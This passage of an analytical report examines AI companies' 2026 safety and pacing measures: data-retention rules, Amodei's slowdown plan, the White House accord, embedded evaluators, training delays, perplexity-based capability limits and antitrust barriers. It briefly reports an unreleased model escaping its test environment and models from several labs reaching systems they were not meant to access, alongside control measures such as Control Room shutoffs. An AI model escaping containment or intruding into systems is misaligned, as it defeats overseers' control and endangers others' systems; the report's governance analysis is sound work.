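| Business with a zero-retention agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose, using invented figures, that Fable won 14% of spending among businesses without a zero-retention agreement and 6% among otherwise similar businesses with one. The eight-point gap would be a fair estimate of the share Fable lost because of the 30-day rule, and any shortfall common to both groups would have to come from price, filters and the suspension. Ramp's 11% combines both groups, and its sample leaves out many large corporations, which are the most likely to have negotiated zero retention. The 11% therefore probably reflects price more than data storage, though Kharazian blamed both.

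Later releases are no easier to interpret. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, was cheaper to run than Fable 5, better at many tasks and free of the retention rule. A bank could have switched to it for any of those reasons. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the basic price the same but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed, which matters to anyone running long jobs. It loosened the filters and relaxed the retention rule at the same time, so a rise in Fable's sales afterward wouldn't settle the question either.

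Anthropic's own behaviour is the best evidence that the retention rule hurt its business. If it had thought price was its only problem, it would have cut the price, and would hardly have consulted a quarter of the hundred largest American companies about where to store their data. The rule probably did most of its damage among large, regulated customers. A few big customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so a safeguard that most customers never notice can still lose too much revenue for Anthropic to keep it.

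## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Anthropic relaxed its data-storage rule after large customers objected. Slowing the development of new models is a bigger sacrifice, because a company that does it alone may lose its technical lead as well as some sales. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. At the time, Anthropic had the most business customers in Ramp's data and some of the strongest models, so this was probably as fair a test as any so far of the theory that a leader can get its rivals to raise their standards.

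### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's earlier pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that developers should improve its capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps. Frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

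Amodei ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is weak on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has an equally good way to watch a foreign laboratory train a model.

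Rivals quickly matched the first step. Within a day, Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk posted only "Dario is right." The rule B + R + P > C predicts this speed, since a few desks and laptops cost a frontier developer almost nothing and a refusal would have looked bad that week.

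But OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei asked anyone to. On 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, it announced that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing needs. Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

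So the company with fewer business customers restrained itself first, because of its own accidents. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Employees were pressing for it too. In July, 1,134 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the industry's leaders agreed in September. Amodei's essay probably explains the wording and date of OpenAI's promise on evaluators, but it can't explain OpenAI's interest in slowing down.

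| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Sees no need to pause | Pauses some frontier training |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the three-step plan | Promises embedded evaluators within a day |
| September | | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Signs the White House accord | Signs the White House accord |
| 15 October | Announces that a METR team has started work inside the company | |
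| 18 November | | Publishes safety rules covering training through to release |
| 22 November | | Its chief scientist proposes common limits |
| 30 November | Announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | Proposes limits on how capable AI may become |

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term President Trump now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

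1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons, and that stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too.
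4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the fixes happen.

This is roughly how a large company already audits its accounts. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that laws might eventually follow. The agreement creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

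The president's invitation explains the signatures much better than Anthropic's example does. Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump against a new regulator, and Huang had dismissed the most alarming predictions as unscientific the same month. Anthropic's many business customers are unlikely to have changed either man's mind in two weeks. Both had good reasons to accept the invitation, since Nvidia needs the U.S. government's permission to sell its best chips abroad and the accord asked for far less than the regulator Zuckerberg feared. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he spoke at the signing about layers of auditing and the need for public confidence in the technology.

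Recent accidents had also made some kind of promise hard to avoid. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they were not supposed to reach, and Anthropic had reported four such cases. The clause on hacking seems to be a response to these accidents.

Anthropic may still have influenced the third layer, because Amodei had just made outside evaluators a public issue. If so, the others accepted a diluted version. The accord has evaluators report to the board and does not call for employee-like access, while Amodei's plan lets them publish what they find. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. The same text therefore allowed Anthropic to claim a first step towards regulation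 and Sacks to claim that regulation was unnecessary.

### What the evaluators can publish

Anthropic carried out its promise in about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was talking to others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team had six members and Anthropic could not veto their reports.

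That goes further than any earlier safety framework, since none of the twelve that SaferAI examined in 2025 let outside testers publish without interference. The first big test came three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

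Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. This is a decent reason, but it makes it harder for evaluators to be both well informed and open, because the facts that best show how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what it means. METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

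OpenAI's follow-through is harder to judge. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes the rules that OpenAI published on 18 November, under which outsiders test its most advanced models before release. That is a narrower job than working inside the company while it trains a model. Other parts of the rules are stricter. Frontier models in training have no direct connection to the internet, and a central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

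The main commitment Google, Meta and xAI have made here is the accord, under which they accept an outside evaluator but choose the evaluator themselves and decide what it may see.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted the time for security and alignment.

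Some less noticed measures may matter more. InfoQ reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining and other capability teams to safety work, and planned to move more than a hundred others. Any important new training method must now pass a safety review before Anthropic uses it in a model. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, held back the public release of some new models until its misuse filters improve, and limited its own staff's use of one model.

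Anthropic's new waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon. He proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and allowing a regulator to extend the wait. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which the model can still work on safety if Anthropic has found it safe.

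The wait would be one of five parts of a federal law. Developers would also have to assess the risks of each major training run and internal deployment, undergo outside tests, accept embedded evaluators, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. The government could block a release or stop training. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards this framework. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, a clear change from the draft bill leaked in October.

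Sacks attacked that draft again after the essay appeared. He pointed out that it defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and counted the computing used to adapt a model afterwards. A start-up that adapted someone else's open-weight model might have to undergo the same audits as Anthropic. This complaint is fair, and raising the threshold would deal with most of it.

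Investors seem not to have minded the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery. Still, it gives little reason to think the delay was a great commercial sacrifice.

### OpenAI's limit on capability

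A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI also worries about AI that behaves perfectly, because people may be unable to control a system they can't understand.

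The proposal builds on one that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made on 22 November. Pachocki wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the text, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

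Pachocki says that models began solving open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The upper end of that range corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Developers would agree not to pass a given score until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

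Perplexity doesn't depend on how much of the research AI did, but scores from different companies can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 90. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, and one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69. The second would be in Pachocki's danger zone and the first well outside it. Dividing the penalty by the number of letters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but developers would also need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

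| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon a new model may help to build the next | How capable a model may become before safeguards catch up |
| Figure | 14 days for itself, 60 to 90 days for everyone by law | None for the first limit |
| Who would check | A regulator and embedded evaluators | Undecided |
| What happens to a company that breaks it | The government could stop its training or release | Undecided |

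*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same gaps in OpenAI's plan. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had paused its own training at what it called a real competitive cost. But the plan doesn't restrict anyone yet, because its limit has no number.

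Anthropic's proposal is easier to apply, though it restricts something less important. A company could wait 14 days after every model and still build one that nobody can control. OpenAI's limit would prevent that if developers agreed on a number and somebody checked that they kept to it.

OpenAI probably timed its statement as a reply to Anthropic's, but the ideas in it had come from OpenAI over the previous fortnight. The two companies, which had similar market shares, were borrowing from each other. In a footnote, Amodei credits OpenAI with having assessed the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer.

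### The other American developers and China

Google, Meta and xAI had taken positions on a common pace before November, with Hassabis in favour, Zuckerberg opposed and Musk wary of letting the largest companies write the rules. None of the three signed either of Monday's statements.

The accord was American, and no Chinese developer signed it. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the US and China had set up for reporting AI incidents, which was the main official progress on the third step of his plan. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and a crackdown on distillation, so he is asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead.

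One Chinese company, Moonshot, might slow down anyway. Its standard for publishing weights depends on how good the closed models already on sale are, so if Anthropic and OpenAI hold back their strongest models, Moonshot should publish weaker ones too. American restraint would then affect Chinese practice, provided that Moonshot keeps to its standard when doing so becomes expensive. DeepSeek has no such public standard.

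### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. This is probably because pretraining is only one part of AI research. During the delay, Anthropic can keep improving its methods with its existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one it replaces. Its rivals can also keep training their own models.

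In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to study the other measure, the wait before a new model can be used in research. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because every new model has to wait in turn. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

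The estimates of two to three days and 37 days don't conflict, because the first is for a single postponement and the second is for a rule that applies to every frontier model. Both are far shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei wanted, which he wrote in September could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

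These forecasts come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They also measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to finish its secure clusters and clean its training data, its next AI model may be safer even if it is barely delayed.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how long safety research will take. He thinks it needs many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown within the United States can't be enough. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the lead allowed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He also believes that good choices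 can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

A few months can seem useful to someone who shares Amodei's confidence, but anyone with Lifland's doubts will think the companies are competing over symbolic gestures.

### The antitrust obstacle

A company can delay its own model without asking anybody, but agreeing with rivals to do so is legally riskier. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists four concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and sharing commercially sensitive information. Even a weak legal case could discourage companies from cooperating.

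A joint delay costs each developer far less than delaying alone because customers have no competitor to switch to. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from putting customers in that position, so the lack of alternatives that makes a joint delay affordable is also the feature most likely to attract a lawsuit.

Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers may struggle to prove this, because companies that reach the same conclusion separately have not broken the law. But one chief executive's public promise to do the same as another does not help the companies' defence, and the case gives company lawyers a reason to object to the next such post.

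Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the conversations, not take part in them. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of OpenAI's own safeguards and of most shared testing, but it's much less clear for the promise OpenAI proposed in November, that nobody will train past a certain score.

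Felstead suggests new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research, and clearer guidance from regulators. American law already limits registered research ventures' liability to ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. That same year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

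The kinds of cooperation Felstead describes differ in how much they need this help. A joint pause reduces the number of products available to customers, while sharing accident reports or testing one another's models does not. Guidance that covered only information sharing would therefore leave out the most important part of Amodei's plan. A law that set the pace itself would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need to agree with its rivals.

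A US waiver would also not protect the companies in Europe, where they all sell. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only special guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability. When Amodei's essay appeared, nobody had asked the EU to extend that guidance to AI safety.
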